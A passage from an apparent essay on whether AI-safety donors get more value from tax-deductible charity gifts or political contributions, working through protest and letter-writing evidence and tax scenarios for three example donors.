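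Neyman guesses that $8.5 million would start about ten policy careers, or $850,000 each. That figure is an average at best, and it doesn't account for people who would have entered the field anyway. A training program could measure this fairly well by comparing the later careers of applicants who just got in with those of applicants who just missed, as researchers do with close elections. Counting successful graduates without such a comparison can credit the program with careers that would have happened anyway, just as counting wins can credit a super PAC with races its candidates would have won without it.

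In 2024 Dickens gave to PauseAI US, mostly because of arguments that Dickens later called vague. Dickens then reviewed the causal evidence on protests in April 2025 and became fairly confident that peaceful protests help. However, the good studies covered nationwide protests, and Dickens found no good evidence on small ones, which are the kind that an AI safety charity can currently organize. The protests had produced no big visible effects after a year. Dickens had expected this because most of their value comes from a small chance that they grow very large, but it means a donor will get little feedback.

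Letter-writing campaigns may have the strongest evidence of any deductible option covered here. The experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan found that emails and calls from constituents changed how state legislators voted. Those results apply equally to a charity and a 501(c)(4) if the message and senders are similar. At an illustrative $20 a call, $3,500 given to a 501(c)(4) pays for 175 calls, while a top-bracket donor could fund about 270 through a charity for the same after-tax cost.

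Technical research is much harder to assess. An extra grant might pay for a method that every AI company adopts or a paper that none of them uses, and it can take years to find out which. An election estimate rests partly on vote counts and field experiments, although its final step, the effect of one House member on existential risk, is as much a guess as the effect of one more researcher. A tax deduction lowers the cost of a charitable gift without making the estimate of its effect more reliable.

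### Three donors

A single donor in the 22 percent bracket who takes the standard deduction and has $3,500 to give can deduct only the first $1,000 of charitable gifts, which saves $220. The donor could therefore give $3,500 to a candidate or $3,720 to a charity at the same after-tax cost, so the political gift has to do only 6 percent more good per dollar to match the charitable one. If the donor already gives $1,000 to a local food bank, that gift uses up the deduction, and further gifts to a candidate or a charity cost the same after tax. Tax should have almost no effect on this decision. Disclosure might affect it, because campaign gifts are public, and *Considerations around career costs of political donations* describes a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton that later lost someone a political appointment.

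The second donor has an adjusted gross income of $1 million and gives cash. If this donor has already given $20,000 to charity this year, a further charitable gift of $5,385 costs $3,500 after tax. At Neyman's launch-day price, electing Bores cost as much as ten policy careers, so a win had to be worth more than that to justify the gift. The deduction raises the threshold to 15 careers. At the middle estimate of $320,000 a point, the deduction raises it from about 38 careers to 58. But if the donor has given nothing else this year, the first $5,000 falls under the floor and isn't deductible, so $3,500 funds a gift of the same size to either charity or politics.

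The hard-money cap matters more to this donor than to the first. Someone with $100,000 to give can give any one candidate only $7,000 across the primary and general elections. The rest has to go to other candidates, a super PAC or a 501(c)(4), and the donor should judge that money by what those recipients would do with it.

The third donor works at an AI company and owns $100,000 of shares that cost almost nothing. Selling them leaves $76,200, enough for 21 maximum gifts of $3,500. The donor could instead give the shares to a 501(c)(4), which would receive the full $100,000, or give a charity about $185,000 of shares at the same after-tax cost. A reader's comment on *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* puts the annual limit on deducting gifts of shares at 30 percent of adjusted gross income, while CPA Practice Advisor reports a 60 percent limit for cash. At the 30 percent limit, the donor would need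 an income of more than $600,000 to deduct all $185,000 in one year.

This donor can also do both by giving the $100,000 of shares to a charity and using the $35,000 tax saving to make ten maximum gifts to candidates. Selling the shares and giving all the proceeds to candidates would fund about 11 more gifts, but the charity would get nothing. Doing both is probably better if only a few candidates are much better on AI than their opponents, since a gift to the eleventh-best candidate is likely to be worth far less than a gift to the best one.

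A donor who wants to give to candidates has to set that money aside before putting the rest in a donor-advised fund, because nothing that goes into the fund can ever reach a campaign. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A donor-advised fund will then be a convenient place for those shares, and Kaufman recommends one because transferring shares to individual charities is a nuisance.
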